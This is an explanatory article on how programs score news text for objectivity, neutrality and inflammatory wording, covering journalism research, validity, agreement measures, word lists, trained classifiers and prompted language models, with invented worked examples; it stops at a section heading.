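# Automated scoring of objectivity, neutrality and inflammatory wording in news

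## What objectivity, neutrality and inflammatory wording mean in news

Automated news scoring uses computer programs to rate news text for properties such as objectivity, political neutrality and hostile language. Some programs count matches against a list of charged words. Others learn from sentences that people have labelled, or prompt a large language model to rate the article. The result is a number or a category, which people often treat as a verdict on the quality of the article or its outlet.

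A good news report gets the facts right, picks the ones that matter and gives the people in it a fair hearing. A program given only the finished text can check very little of this, because it has no record of what happened or of what the reporter left out. It can analyze the wording, so wording is used as a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for quality, which nobody can measure directly. In *Maintaining Journalistic Integrity in the Digital Age*, Bojic, Prodanovic and colleagues propose a framework of ten journalism standards, including objectivity, balance, sensationalism and factual accuracy, with a specially trained language model to apply them. They note that earlier systems often cover only particular aspects of quality.

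Three of these proxies recur throughout the field. In automated scoring, objectivity usually means wording that describes without judging. "The bridge closed on Monday" counts as objective, but "the bridge closed far too late" does not, because "far too late" is a judgment. A sentence can be objective in this sense and still be false. Computer scientists call the task of sorting sentences this way subjectivity detection.

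A news report is neutral when its author takes no stance for or against a person, party or position. It can quote a furious politician at length, as long as the author doesn't adopt the politician's anger. Neutrality differs from political lean, which is how closely a text matches one camp's positions. A text can lean without any sign of the author's feelings.

Inflammatory wording is wording likely to arouse anger or hostility, especially towards a group. It is scored out of concern about incitement, which is speech that urges hostile acts or is likely to produce them. Whether speech incites depends on the speaker, the audience and the timing as well as the wording, so a program that rates wording assesses only one of these factors. Courts have their own tests for incitement.

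### Roots in journalism research

The proxies come from a professional norm. Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, traces how American reporters came to see it as their duty to separate facts from values, keep a cool tone and represent each leading side of a controversy fairly. These duties are close to the three qualities scored today, although keeping a cool tone is a much weaker requirement than putting nobody in danger. Zampa (2016), in *Objectivity in Newsmaking*, quotes Schudson's older definitions, in which facts are assertions "open to independent validation" and values are preferences about what the world should be. A false statement about a vote count is a "fact" in this sense because it can be checked, so a program that sorts facts from values will put it with the facts.

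The Swedish political scientist Jörgen Westerståhl (1977) gave a fuller account of objectivity in *Objektivitet i massmedier*. He based it on the rules for Swedish public broadcasting, which required factuality and impartiality but did not use the word objectivity. Westerståhl divided factuality into truth and relevance, and impartiality into balance and neutral presentation. Balance can mean strictly equal treatment, as with two sides in a referendum, or only non-partisanship, where every important party gets some hearing but the amounts may differ. Presentation is neutral when reporters avoid wording that identifies them with the party in question or distances them from it. This last requirement applies to straight news, not commentary, and Westerståhl thought it was normally easy to meet and check.

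For example, in a study of a month of Vietnam war coverage in 1968, the word "enemy" in Swedish news reports referred to North Vietnam or the National Liberation Front in just over 90 per cent of cases. The usage disappeared once somebody pointed it out. Westerståhl attributed it to carelessness in translating American copy.

Today's scores mostly measure neutral presentation. Judging truth and relevance largely requires information from outside the text. Westerståhl's own content analyses also focused more on impartiality. He argued that researchers should look where signs of partisanship are easiest to find, because a partisan attitude that shows in one respect probably affects the rest. This is still the best defence of using a proxy, and it holds when the visible sign and the hidden fault have the same cause. By Westerståhl's own account, that was not so in the "enemy" case, where the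 slanted word came from haste and the researchers could infer little from it about anyone's sympathies.

Rosengren, a sociologist writing in the same journal issue, objected that the Swedish studies usually judged broadcasters by comparing them with other media, so an outlet near the middle of the field would pass even if the whole field was wrong. Rosengren cited a newspaper columnist's thought experiment: had anyone applied the method to American television in 1965, Safer, one of the few correspondents to report the mass killing in Vietnam, would have failed. Rosengren favoured comparing coverage with evidence from outside the media, such as official statistics or parliamentary minutes. Westerståhl agreed that such data could be valuable but had found no long series of them for the events in question. Most automated scores also lack such evidence.

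In *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of a 1972 article, Tuchman drew on observations at a metropolitan daily with a circulation of about 250,000 to describe the routines that let reporters call a story objective. Reporters pair one side's claim with the other's, add supporting facts, put contentious words in quotation marks and open with the main facts. Editors label anything more interpretive "news analysis". For example, a senator might claim that the country has fallen behind in missile development, which the reporter cannot verify before the deadline. The reporter can still verify that the senator said it and that the defence secretary denied it, and a story with both statements looks fair whoever is right.

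Tuchman concluded that the routines protect reporters from libel suits, angry superiors and critics. They are evidence of an attempt at objectivity but do not guarantee it, and they can even hide a reporter's own view. One reporter who sympathised with an anti-draft march called it "incredibly successful", in quotation marks but without naming a source. The editors, who opposed the march, approved of the reporter's work. Quotation marks, attributions and paired claims are also what a program can detect, so an automated score built on them may reward the use of these routines rather than objectivity.

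### Four sentences that separate the proxies

Suppose a local paper prints the following, all of it invented:

- "Thursday's council debate was long and rather dull."
- "The mayor has missed 11 of this year's 30 council meetings."
- "Forty asylum seekers live in the former hotel on Mill Lane, which has no night guard."
- "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the library."

Calling the debate dull is a judgement, because no record could settle whether it was, so the remark should lower an objectivity score. It should not affect scores for neutrality or inflammatory wording, because it favours no party and is hostile to nobody.

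The attendance figure is descriptive, and anyone can check it against the minutes. But if the mayor's chief opponent missed 14 meetings and the paper knowingly left that out, the article works against the mayor without using a slanted word. Researchers call this informational bias, which comes from the choice of facts, to distinguish it from lexical bias, which comes from the choice of words. A program given only this article will score it as neutral.

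The sentence about the hotel is ordinary local reporting in a quiet year, but in a week when crowds have attacked similar hostels in nearby towns, an attacker could use it to learn the address and that nobody is guarding the building. A score computed from the words alone is the same in both cases.

Suppose the council actually voted 7 to 4 to keep the library open. The printed sentence would then be false, but it would still pass on all three proxies because it is descriptive, takes no side and contains no inflammatory wording.

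In real news text, judgment, side-taking and hostile wording often occur together. *Revealing Media Bias in News Articles* (Hamborg, 2023) gives the example of "freedom fighters" and "terrorists", which can refer to the same people. A writer who chooses "terrorists" judges them, takes a side and stirs hostility with a single noun. Because these features overlap so often, a program can look accurate on everyday articles while responding to a different feature from the one it is meant to measure.

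### Construct validity

Social scientists call an abstract property such as neutrality or news quality a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea to computer science with examples from outside the news. For instance, income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status and works tolerably well, but it understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

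Before validity comes reliability, which is whether the same input gets the same result twice. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Nobody's teaching changes that much. A simple model of measurement shows why reliability is still not enough. Write each measurement as the true value plus an error:

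score = true value + error

Averaging many measurements brings the result closer to the truth when the errors are random and scatter evenly around zero, but it does not remove systematic error, which pushes the measurements in the same direction. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses this distinction, along with Jacobs and Wallach's framework, to examine language models that judge text. Averaging a hundred neutrality scores from such a model would reduce the random variation, but it would not correct a tendency to score every crime story too low.

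Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers argue for it by answering a set of questions. Four of the questions Jacobs and Wallach list apply directly to news scores.

A score based on wording covers only part of neutrality, because it misses which facts a story includes, as with the mayor's attendance. It is also an incomplete measure of news quality, since it does not measure whether the story is true.

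One way to check a score is to compare it with other measures of the same thing. *Defining and Measuring News Media Quality* (2022) rated the content of fifty Swiss news outlets in two rounds, with about 21,000 and 18,600 items, and compared the ratings with two representative surveys of more than 2,100 people each. The correlations were high. This is some evidence that the ratings are valid, because two such different methods are unlikely to share every error. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement is misleading when measures share a flaw. For example, tools that predict reoffending from arrest records will tend to agree with each other, even though they all mistake arrests for crimes. Similarly, two news classifiers trained on the same labelled sentences may agree because they learned the same errors.

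A score should not track things it isn't meant to measure. Some American health systems picked patients for extra care by predicted cost, assuming that cost tracks need. In one model that researchers examined, only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black, the reverse of what known health disparities would suggest. Cost reflected access to care as well as need. The equivalent fault in news would be an "inflammatory" score that rises whenever an article mentions a minority, even when the wording is calm.

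A score should predict outcomes related to what it measures. An inflammatory-wording score, for instance, should help predict how angry readers' comments are, and a quality score should help predict how often an outlet has to print corrections. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from the test that computer scientists usually run, which is whether a program can predict the labels on text it has not seen. A program may do that very well even when the labels have little to do with the concept they are meant to measure.

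### The dispute over what news quality is

Judging whether a score covers all of news quality requires knowing what news quality includes. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct "essentially contested" when it has several, sometimes conflicting, meanings, and they advise stating which meaning a measure adopts. News quality is such a construct. Its criteria depend on beliefs about the ideal society, according to *Defining and Measuring News Media Quality*, and the Swiss ratings openly adopt one such belief, Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a democracy based on public deliberation. The ratings' match with the surveys suggests that Swiss audiences largely share this ideal, but it doesn't show that they are right to share it or that audiences elsewhere would agree.

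The sharpest disagreement is over whether news should include judgement. Westerståhl holds that citizens in a democracy must make up their own minds and need factual, impartial news to do so. Ward (2012) argues that the traditional version of objectivity, which excludes all evaluation, is no longer adequate, but wants to keep the ideal in a new form. Hamborg likewise assumes that news should assess events and their implications as well as report facts. If a reporter writes that a minister's figures do not add up, the sentence oversteps on the traditional view but is the most useful one in the article on the other. A program that subtracts points for judgement will penalise it. Both camps want informed citizens but disagree about whether people reason better with the reporter's assessment or without it, and text analysis cannot settle that.

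None of the three proxies measures whether an event deserves coverage. In a 1983 article in English that returned to the eight Swedish studies, Westerståhl concluded that the tested criteria needed to be supplemented with a theory of interests to deal with the significance of different news items.

Much of the disagreement about objectivity is hidden because people use the same words for different things. At the 1977 conference where Westerståhl spoke, the philosopher Hermerén observed that "objective" is a term of praise, so people with opposed politics can all favour objectivity while applying the word to quite different things. Computer science has a milder version of this problem. In *The Media Bias Taxonomy*, Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) started from 3,140 search results, kept 96 papers on detecting media bias by computer, and found the central concept loosely defined.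 Some researchers write of "linguistic bias" and others of "bias by word choice", and nobody has settled the boundary between them. Anyone who builds a quality score has to choose a definition, and that choice implies a view of what news is for.

### Annotator agreement and macro-F1

Similar disputes arise on a small scale whenever two people label the same sentences. Researchers therefore report annotator agreement, which measures how much more often independent raters agree than they would by chance. They then compare a program's output with the raters' labels, often using a score called macro-F1. Both measures can be calculated from the ten invented sentences below.

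| Sentence | Rater A | Rater B | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The council's budget is a disgrace. | judges | judges | judges |
| 2. Residents deserve better than this. | judges | judges | describes |
| 3. The mayor finally took questions on Tuesday. | judges | describes | describes |
| 4. The new library is popular with students. | describes | judges | describes |
| 5. Police called the attack "brutal". | describes | describes | judges |
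| 6. The council has 11 members. | describes | describes | describes |
| 7. The meeting began at six. | describes | describes | describes |
| 8. The local tax will rise by 2 per cent. | describes | describes | describes |
| 9. The mayor declined to comment. | describes | describes | describes |
| 10. The next vote is in March. | describes | describes | describes |

The raters agree on eight sentences out of ten. Part of that is luck. Each of them used "judges" for three sentences and "describes" for seven, and two people who scattered labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the sentences. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

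kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but is calculated from disagreement, and it can handle more than two raters and missing labels. It pools all 20 labels, 6 "judges" and 14 "describes". Two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with probability 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19) = 0.44, while the raters actually differ on 0.20 of the sentences, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.44, or about 0.55. Eighty per cent agreement therefore gives only a middling alpha. The shortfall from 1 comes entirely from two sentences, and the disagreement over one of them depends on the word "finally".

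Now suppose the raters talk over sentences 3 and 4 and settle on rater A's label for both. Column A becomes the reference, and the program matches it on seven sentences, for an accuracy of 70 per cent. A lazier program that answers "describes" every time also gets 70 per cent, without finding a single judgement. Macro-F1 exposes the difference. For each category it combines precision, the share of the program's uses of a label that are right, with recall, the share of the true cases that the program finds. The combination is called F1:

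F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program labeled two sentences "judges" and was right about one, so its precision is 1/2. It found one of the three judging sentences, so its recall is 1/3. Together these give an F1 of 0.40 for "judges". For "describes", precision is 6/8 and recall is 6/7, which gives an F1 of 0.80. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.60, and it counts a rare category as much as a common one. The lazy program gets 0 for "judges" and 0.82 for "describes", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

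Both kinds of figure depend on the labels. The raters accepted "brutal" in sentence 5 because the police said it, a convention that the reporters Tuchman studied would have recognised. If that convention is a mistake, a program that reproduces the raters' labels perfectly will repeat the mistake and still score a macro-F1 of 1.

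## How a text is turned into a score

Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted language models can all score this invented passage of 40 words:

> The council paid a fine of £9,000 after a theft at the museum. The mayor said the loss was not a disaster. Residents called the reply "shameful". The reckless council finally revealed that it had sent the only guard home.

A careful reader would probably find the writer's own judgement only in the last sentence, in "reckless" and, more faintly, in "finally". The mayor and the residents have opinions too, but the writer only reports them. In a good objectivity score, only the last sentence should therefore count against the text.

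### Counting words

A lexicon is a list of words with scores or categories. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) trace the method to computer-assisted content analysis in the early 1960s. Computer scientists later took it up as a marketing tool, for example to sum up customers' product reviews. The simplest score is a proportion:

score = words in the text that are on the list / all words in the text

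If the list contains "fine", "theft", "loss", "disaster", "shameful", "reckless" and "finally", the passage has seven matches and scores 7/40, or 0.175. Counting only the writer's own judgements would give 2/40, or 0.05, so the list produces a score 3.5 times as high as it should be.

Many lists measure tone, meaning how positive or negative a text is. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to subtract the number of negative words from the number of positive words. Here "fine" would count as positive, "finally" has no tone and the other five are negative, so the score per word is (1 − 5)/40, or −0.10.

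Tools combine the matches in different ways. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial program, reports each category as a percentage of all words, here 2.5 per cent positive and 12.5 per cent negative. SentiStrength, a program for short social media messages, takes the strongest positive and the strongest negative expression, and users often add the two. If "shameful" rates −4 and "fine" rates +2, the passage gets −2. Adding ten more insults as strong as "shameful" would leave that score unchanged but sharply raise LIWC's negative percentage.

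### Clues and patterns

A theft is unpleasant, but reporting one is not an opinion, so a list of negative words is a poor guide to objectivity. Riloff and Wiebe (2003), in *Learning Extraction Patterns for Subjective Expressions*, worked with a lexicon made for subjectivity itself. They split its entries into strong clues, which seldom occur without a subjective meaning, and weak clues, which often have both subjective and objective uses. Two rules then label sentences:

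- A sentence is subjective if it contains at least two strong clues.
- A sentence is objective if it contains no strong clue, and if it and its two neighbours together contain no strong clue and at most one weak one.

Any other sentence stays unlabelled. If "disaster", "shameful" and "reckless" are strong clues and the other four words are weak, the last three sentences of the passage have one strong clue each, which is too few for the first rule and too many for the second. The opening sentence has two weak clues and the sentence after it has a strong one, so the program leaves it unlabelled too.

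Riloff and Wiebe accepted that their rules would miss many sentences in exchange for labels they could trust. On 2,197 sentences that people had labelled, the subjective rule was right 91.5 per cent of the time but found only 31.9 per cent of the subjective sentences. The objective rule was right 82.6 per cent of the time and found 16.4 per cent of the objective ones. It relies on the absence of subjective clues because no word reliably makes a sentence objective. Even a sentence about share prices can be a sarcastic opinion.

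The labels that the rules did produce became training material. Riloff and Wiebe ran the rules over 302,163 sentences of foreign news in English and kept 17,000 subjective and 17,000 objective ones. A second program then searched these for extraction patterns, which are grammatical frames with an open slot. The pattern "[someone] dealt blow", for instance, matches "the experience dealt a stiff blow to his pride", which a search for a fixed phrase would miss. Each pattern gets a probability:

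P(subjective | pattern) = subjective training sentences with the pattern / all training sentences with the pattern

Some of the results would surprise people who compile word lists by hand. The pattern "[someone] was asked" occurred 11 times, always in subjective sentences, while "[someone] asked" occurred 128 times, only 63 per cent of them in subjective sentences. Reporters in this collection often used the passive when somebody was asked for an opinion. All 12 occurrences of "the fact is" were also in subjective sentences. These percentages should be read with care because the training labels came from the word-list rules, not from people. On sentences labelled by people, 71 to 85 per cent of the pattern matches were in subjective sentences, depending on how strictly Riloff and Wiebe chose the patterns.

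They then used the most reliable patterns to label more sentences as subjective. An unlabelled sentence now qualified if it contained two such patterns, or one pattern and one strong clue. If "[someone] revealed" were one of these patterns, the last sentence of the museum passage would be labelled subjective, because it also contains the strong clue "reckless". This change identified another 7.2 per cent of the subjective sentences but lowered precision by 1.1 percentage points. A later paper, *Creating Subjective and Objective Sentence Classifiers from Unannotated Texts* (Wiebe and Riloff, 2005), also used learned patterns for objective sentences, and identified substantially more objective sentences than earlier work had at similar precision.

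The definition behind these tools matters when they are applied to news, because it covers more than the writer's own opinions. Riloff and Wiebe count a sentence as subjective if it expresses anybody's opinion, emotion or speculation. One of their examples reports Western countries' frustration at Robert Mugabe's election victory. Under that definition, a program is correct to flag "Residents called the reply 'shameful'" as subjective, but the same flag is an error in a score for the writer's objectivity. Riloff and Wiebe also cite an earlier study in which 44 per cent of the sentences in a news collection were subjective, even without the editorials and reviews.

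### What Wikipedia editors change

Slanted wording often contains no opinion word. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, looked for slanted wording in the corrections Wikipedia editors make under the site's neutrality policy. They took 7,464 articles with a past or present neutrality dispute and kept short edits whose comment mentioned point of view. This gave 16,819 pairs of wording from before and after an edit. They sorted a sample of 100 edits by the kind of word the editor had objected to.

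| Kind of wording | Share of edits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factive verbs, which take for granted that what follows is true | 3% | revealed | indicated |
| Entailments, words that imply a further claim | 25% | murdered | killed |
| Assertive verbs, which make a statement sound more or less certain | 11% | claimed | stated |
| Hedges, which weaken a statement | 4% | possibly higher | higher |
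| Intensifiers, which add praise or force | 19% | fantastic | accurate |
| One-sided terms, which belong to one camp in a dispute | 38% | liberated | captured |

The first four kinds affect how believable a statement seems, and together make up 43 per cent of the sample. In the museum passage, "revealed" is a factive verb, meaning that it presents the guard's absence as a fact. That is harmless if the guard was sent home, but slanted if the council disputes it. Recasens and colleagues found that one editor replaced "pointed out" with "said", while another replaced "states" with "points out". A word list cannot represent both corrections, because it either includes an expression or does not.

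The program that Recasens and colleagues built weighs matches with the lists alongside other evidence instead of only counting them. For every word in a sentence, it records the word itself, its grammatical role, which lists it appears on and whether the two words on either side appear on them. A statistical method called logistic regression then gives each feature a weight and estimates how likely an editor is to change the word. In 34 per cent of 230 test sentences, the program's top guess was the word the editor had changed. The most popular answer among ten online workers was right in 37 per cent. A model using only Riloff and Wiebe's subjective words scored 17 per cent, and Wikipedia's list of words to avoid scored 10 per cent.

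These figures measure only how well the program finds the biased wording in a sentence known to contain some, because every test sentence came from a neutrality edit. The program would also flag wording in a neutral sentence such as "The council paid a fine of £9,000 after a theft at the museum".

Recasens and colleagues also compiled a lexicon of 654 words that editors had removed from at least two articles. Of these, 433 were on neither of the existing lists of subjective and emotional words. Many of the new words came from controversial topics, such as "abortion" and "same-sex". The lexicon added little to the program's accuracy. Scoring articles by counting its words would also be risky, because a dry report on an abortion ruling would score as biased just because of its subject.

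### Errors of word lists and their repair

The museum passage contains four common traps.

**Negation.** The mayor said the loss was not a disaster, but a plain count still scores "disaster" as a negative word. Boukes and colleagues point to studies that measured bad economic news by counting articles with the word "recession", which would include an article announcing that the recession is over. SentiStrength and a similar tool called Pattern have rules for words such as "not". A rule that flips the sign turns "disaster" into a positive word, which moves the tone of the passage from −0.10 to (2 − 4)/40, or −0.05. That goes too far, because denying that a loss is a disaster doesn't mean calling it good.

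**Quotation.** Deleting everything inside quotation marks removes "shameful". It leaves "disaster", because the passage reports the mayor's words without quoting them directly. To remove that word too, a program would have to work out who is speaking. Deletion also lets reporters' own opinions escape scoring when they put them in quotation marks, as the reporter in Tuchman's study did.

**Topic words.** Words such as "theft" and "loss" describe what happened. A word list can leave out such terms, but then it fits only one subject. For Dutch economic news, Damstra and Boukes made a list of 65 words that mostly express hope or fear, such as "confidence" and "panic". This avoided counting terms like "recession", which may be negated later in an article.

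**Double meanings.** The "fine" in the passage is a penalty. Software that identifies parts of speech can tell this noun from the adjective, but it can't distinguish the two meanings of "cool", which is an adjective whether it describes a drink or a hairstyle.

With all of these repairs, the passage could score 2/40, the same as the human reading. But the repairs were made to fit a known passage. Nobody knows in advance which words in a new article will be scored wrongly, so the only way to find out how well a list works is to compare its scores with human ones.

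### Dictionary scores against human coding

*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared many dictionaries, older and newer forms of machine learning, and human coding in measuring the tone of Dutch economic headlines. None of the dictionaries came close to an acceptable level of validity. Machine learning did substantially better, and trained coders and online workers did best.

Economic news should be one of the easier subjects for a dictionary because almost everybody regards rising unemployment as bad, which is partly why Boukes and colleagues chose it. They compared five ready-made tools and two purpose-built lists with human coding of Dutch headlines and full articles. The ready-made tools agreed poorly with each other and were mostly too unreliable for research. They did no better on headlines than on articles. A small purpose-built list did as well as the large established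 ones, since extra words help little when most of them are unrelated to the topic.

Part of the trouble is that these tools were developed or tested on text other than news. The Dutch word scores in Pattern come from 14,000 online book reviews, and SentiStrength's developers tested the original English version on comments from MySpace, an early social network. A book reviewer who writes "gripping" or "dull" is judging one book, whereas a news article may cover several people and events. English tools have the same weakness. Boukes and colleagues cite a comparison in which English dictionaries had an average correlation with one another of only 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

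When tools disagree this much, the choice of tool can decide the result. Chan and colleagues calculated 37 dictionary scores for one collection of news, and their findings varied widely depending on which score they used. A researcher could therefore find support for almost any theory by trying several dictionaries and reporting only the one that fits.

*Analyzing Subjectivity Using a Transformer-Based Regressor Trained on Naïve Speakers' Judgements* (Savinova and Moscoso del Prado Martín, 2023) compares automated scores for subjectivity, rather than tone, with human ratings. The sentences were about crime and Covid-19 and came from the articles and Facebook posts of four British news organisations. Native English speakers rated 400 of them from 1 (objective) to 7 (subjective), with five raters per sentence and only a brief definition as guidance. On 50 test sentences, Pattern's subjectivity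 score correlated with the average human rating at 0.28. A model trained on about 300 of the other rated sentences reached 0.79.

Squaring the correlations shows that the rule-based score accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in the raters' scores, and the trained model about 62 per cent. One test sentence reported that the serial killer Rose West "was convicted of 10 murders" and is serving life. On a scale from 0 (entirely objective) to 1, the raters gave it 0, Pattern gave it 0.95 and the trained model gave it 0.08.

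The test used only 50 sentences, and on a further 100 the trained model's correlation fell to 0.61. That is still about as close as one human rater came to the average of the others. The evidence against using ready-made word lists to measure news wording is strong, because it comes from two languages and covers both tone and subjectivity. Lists remain useful for some purposes, because anybody can see exactly which words produced a score.

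### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from labeled sentences by adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits the labels, so it needs no list of charged words. In *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, Hube and Fetahu (2019) tested such a model on statements from Wikipedia, and it beat methods that relied on word lists and other hand-made features.

Most current classifiers are built on a pretrained encoder such as Google's BERT or its successor RoBERTa. An encoder has learned general patterns of language, typically by filling in hidden words across a huge body of text. It turns each word into a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. "Fine" therefore gets different numbers in "a fine of £9,000" and "fine weather", and "disaster" gets different numbers in "a disaster" and "not a disaster". This distinguishes many double meanings before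 the classifier is trained on any labelled sentences.

A small added layer combines these numbers into a single value, z, for the whole sentence. A standard formula converts z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90 that the sentence is judging, and a z of −0.4 gives 0.40. Before training, the values are close to guesswork. Training improves them by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels. With y = 1 for a judging sentence and y = 0 for a descriptive one, the loss over N sentences is:

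loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms counts for any sentence, because y is either 0 or 1. Suppose a partly trained classifier gives the four museum sentences these probabilities:

| Sentence | Label | Probability of judging | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fine | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2. The mayor's reply | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3. "Shameful" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
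| 4. The reckless council | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average loss is 0.24, and over half of it comes from the third sentence. The training program calculates which small changes to the internal numbers would reduce the loss, makes them and moves on to the next batch. The classifier learns from the raters' labels how to treat quotations. Here the raters decided that reported insults don't count, so training would lower the probability for "shameful". If they had decided that reported insults count, the label would be 1, the average loss would be 0.34, and training would raise that probability.

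Too much training makes a model memorise its examples. Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, guard against this in the usual way. They set aside a fifth of the sentences for a final test and a tenth of the remainder for checking progress. They train for up to ten passes through the other sentences, stopping early if the checks show no improvement for three passes. They then run the final test once, on the best version only. To save computing power, they freeze the encoder and train a small set of added numbers alongside it.

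To turn a score into a yes or no, somebody has to choose a threshold. At 0.5 the classifier in the table flags only the sentence about the reckless council, and at 0.35 it also flags the one with "shameful". When Savinova and Moscoso del Prado Martín raised their threshold from 0.5 to about 0.62, their model's accuracy on the 50 test sentences rose from 86 to 92 per cent, a gain of three sentences. They chose the new threshold using those same 50 sentences, so part of the gain may be luck. Testing a threshold on sentences that weren't used to choose it avoids this problem.

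### Where the labels come from

Having people label sentences one at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for faster sources of labels. A classifier learns something slightly different from each source.

In expert marking, the most direct method, a research team writes its own definition of bias and has people apply it to real news. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) used this method to build BABE, a collection of 3,700 sentences from American news sites. Master's students were trained to mark slanted words and then judge the whole sentence, and the majority judgment decided the label. The raters marked about 40 sentences an hour, and the work cost roughly €10,000.

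Wikipedia's neutrality edits provide free labels: the wording before an edit counts as biased and the wording after it as neutral. The Wiki Neutrality Corpus contains 180,000 such sentence pairs, nearly fifty times the number of sentences in BABE. Because both versions usually share a topic and most of their words, a model can't separate them by subject and has to rely on what the editor changed. But an edit records one editor's opinion on one day, the edited sentence may still contain other slanted words, and encyclopedia prose differs from news.

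Researchers have trained a RoBERTa model first on the Wikipedia pairs and then on BABE. According to a later analysis that Fahs and colleagues describe, the model gave too much weight to politically charged words and missed slant in the framing. Training on the Wikipedia pairs seems to have partly reintroduced the topic-word error of the old lexicons.

Labelling headlines by outlet takes even less work. Spinde and colleagues collected almost 129,000 headlines on divisive American topics. They labelled headlines as biased if the outlet had a partisan leaning on a published media bias chart, and as neutral if it had high journalistic standards. This means that even a plain headline such as "Senate passes budget" is labelled biased if it comes from a partisan site. The team called these labels noisy and used them only for a first round of training, before the expert labels, and never to test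 a model. This first round gave a small improvement for BERT and none for RoBERTa on the full set of sentences.

Random mislabelling would do limited harm over so many headlines. Systematic error is a greater danger, because a publisher's headlines share other features, such as house style, favourite subjects and columnists' names. A classifier can reduce its loss by recognising these features, and it will then score the publisher rather than the wording.

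Savinova and Moscoso del Prado Martín demonstrated this kind of failure with film texts. A widely used training set labels 5,000 snippets from film reviews as subjective and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries as objective. The "objective" half includes the line "What better place for a writer to pick up a girl?" A classifier they trained on this set learned the film labels almost perfectly, but in their news sentences it found only two of the nine that people had rated subjective. They concluded that it had learned to tell reviews from plot summaries.

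Newspapers' own section labels carry a similar risk, since opinion pages and news pages cover different subjects. *Automated text classification of opinion vs. news French press articles* (Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon, 2024) describes a set of 40,000 Belgian articles assembled to reduce this risk. The researchers identified the topics of the opinion pieces, then collected news articles on those topics in the same proportions. A classifier trained on these articles can't succeed just by associating politics with opinion. It may still learn other habits of the genre, such as a columnist's use of "I", which are related to judgement but not the same as it.

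Expert labels on news sentences are the best of these sources for scoring news wording. The others work better as preparation for using expert labels than as a replacement for them.

### Prompting a language model

A user can give a prompted language model a written definition of objectivity, whereas a classifier can learn what it means only from examples. Prompting therefore requires no labelled sentences for training, but the user still needs some to check the results.

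An earlier method also used no labelled examples, but it left out the definition. It uses a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The model is given a news sentence with the statements "This example is biased" and "This example is not biased", and the method picks whichever seems to follow more strongly. Fahs and colleagues tried this with four models on BABE, and three did no better than chance or barely beat it. This is unsurprising because "The reckless council" does not imply any claim about bias, and nothing in the test explained what "biased" meant. They tried only this wording of the two statements. They also cite work on political bias in which text-generating models, the kind people now prompt, came closer to human labels without training.

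A usable prompt for the museum passage might read:

> Objective wording describes events without judging them. Consider only the writer's own words. Ignore opinions that the writer attributes to others, and ignore how unpleasant the events are. For each sentence, quote any word that expresses the writer's judgement, or write "none". Then rate the passage from 0 (no sentence contains judgement) to 10 (every sentence does).

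The prompt begins with a definition that explains in plain English how to treat quotations and topic words, which the lexicon could not handle. It also describes both ends of the scale, because "rate objectivity from 0 to 10" alone doesn't specify what a 3 means, or even which end is good. Adding a few rated examples would define the scale more precisely.

The order of the last two requests also matters, because a language model writes its reply one piece at a time and each piece depends on the text before it. The reasons can affect the number only if they come first; otherwise they can only justify a number already given. Asking for exact quotations also makes it possible to check, with a simple search, that the quoted words appear in the article.

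Suppose the model returns "none" for the first three sentences, "reckless" and "finally" for the fourth, and a score of 3 for the passage. Some systems also show the probability the model assigned to each possible score. If those probabilities are 0.2 for 2, 0.5 for 3 and 0.3 for 4, the weighted average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.1. The average separates articles that would otherwise tie at 3. Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers has much the same effect.

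Without the instruction about opinions attributed to others, "shameful" would count toward the rating, and perhaps "disaster" too, so the rating might rise to 6 or 7 without any change to the article. This flexibility is the method's main attraction, and the Media Bias Detector, a University of Pennsylvania project, relies on prompts to label news coverage. But it also makes a published score hard to interpret without the exact prompt and model version. A written reason helps a human checker find mistakes. It is weaker evidence of how the model reached its rating, because a model can write a sensible reason for a rating it would have given anyway.

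Here is how the methods treated the passage, using the assumed word list, probabilities and replies from above:

| Sentence | Words on the list | Clue rules | Classifier, threshold 0.5 | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fine | fine, theft | no label | describes | none |
| 2. The mayor's reply | loss, disaster | no label | describes | none |
| 3. "Shameful" | shameful | no label | describes | none |
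| 4. The reckless council | reckless, finally | no label | judges | reckless, finally |

### From sentences to an article

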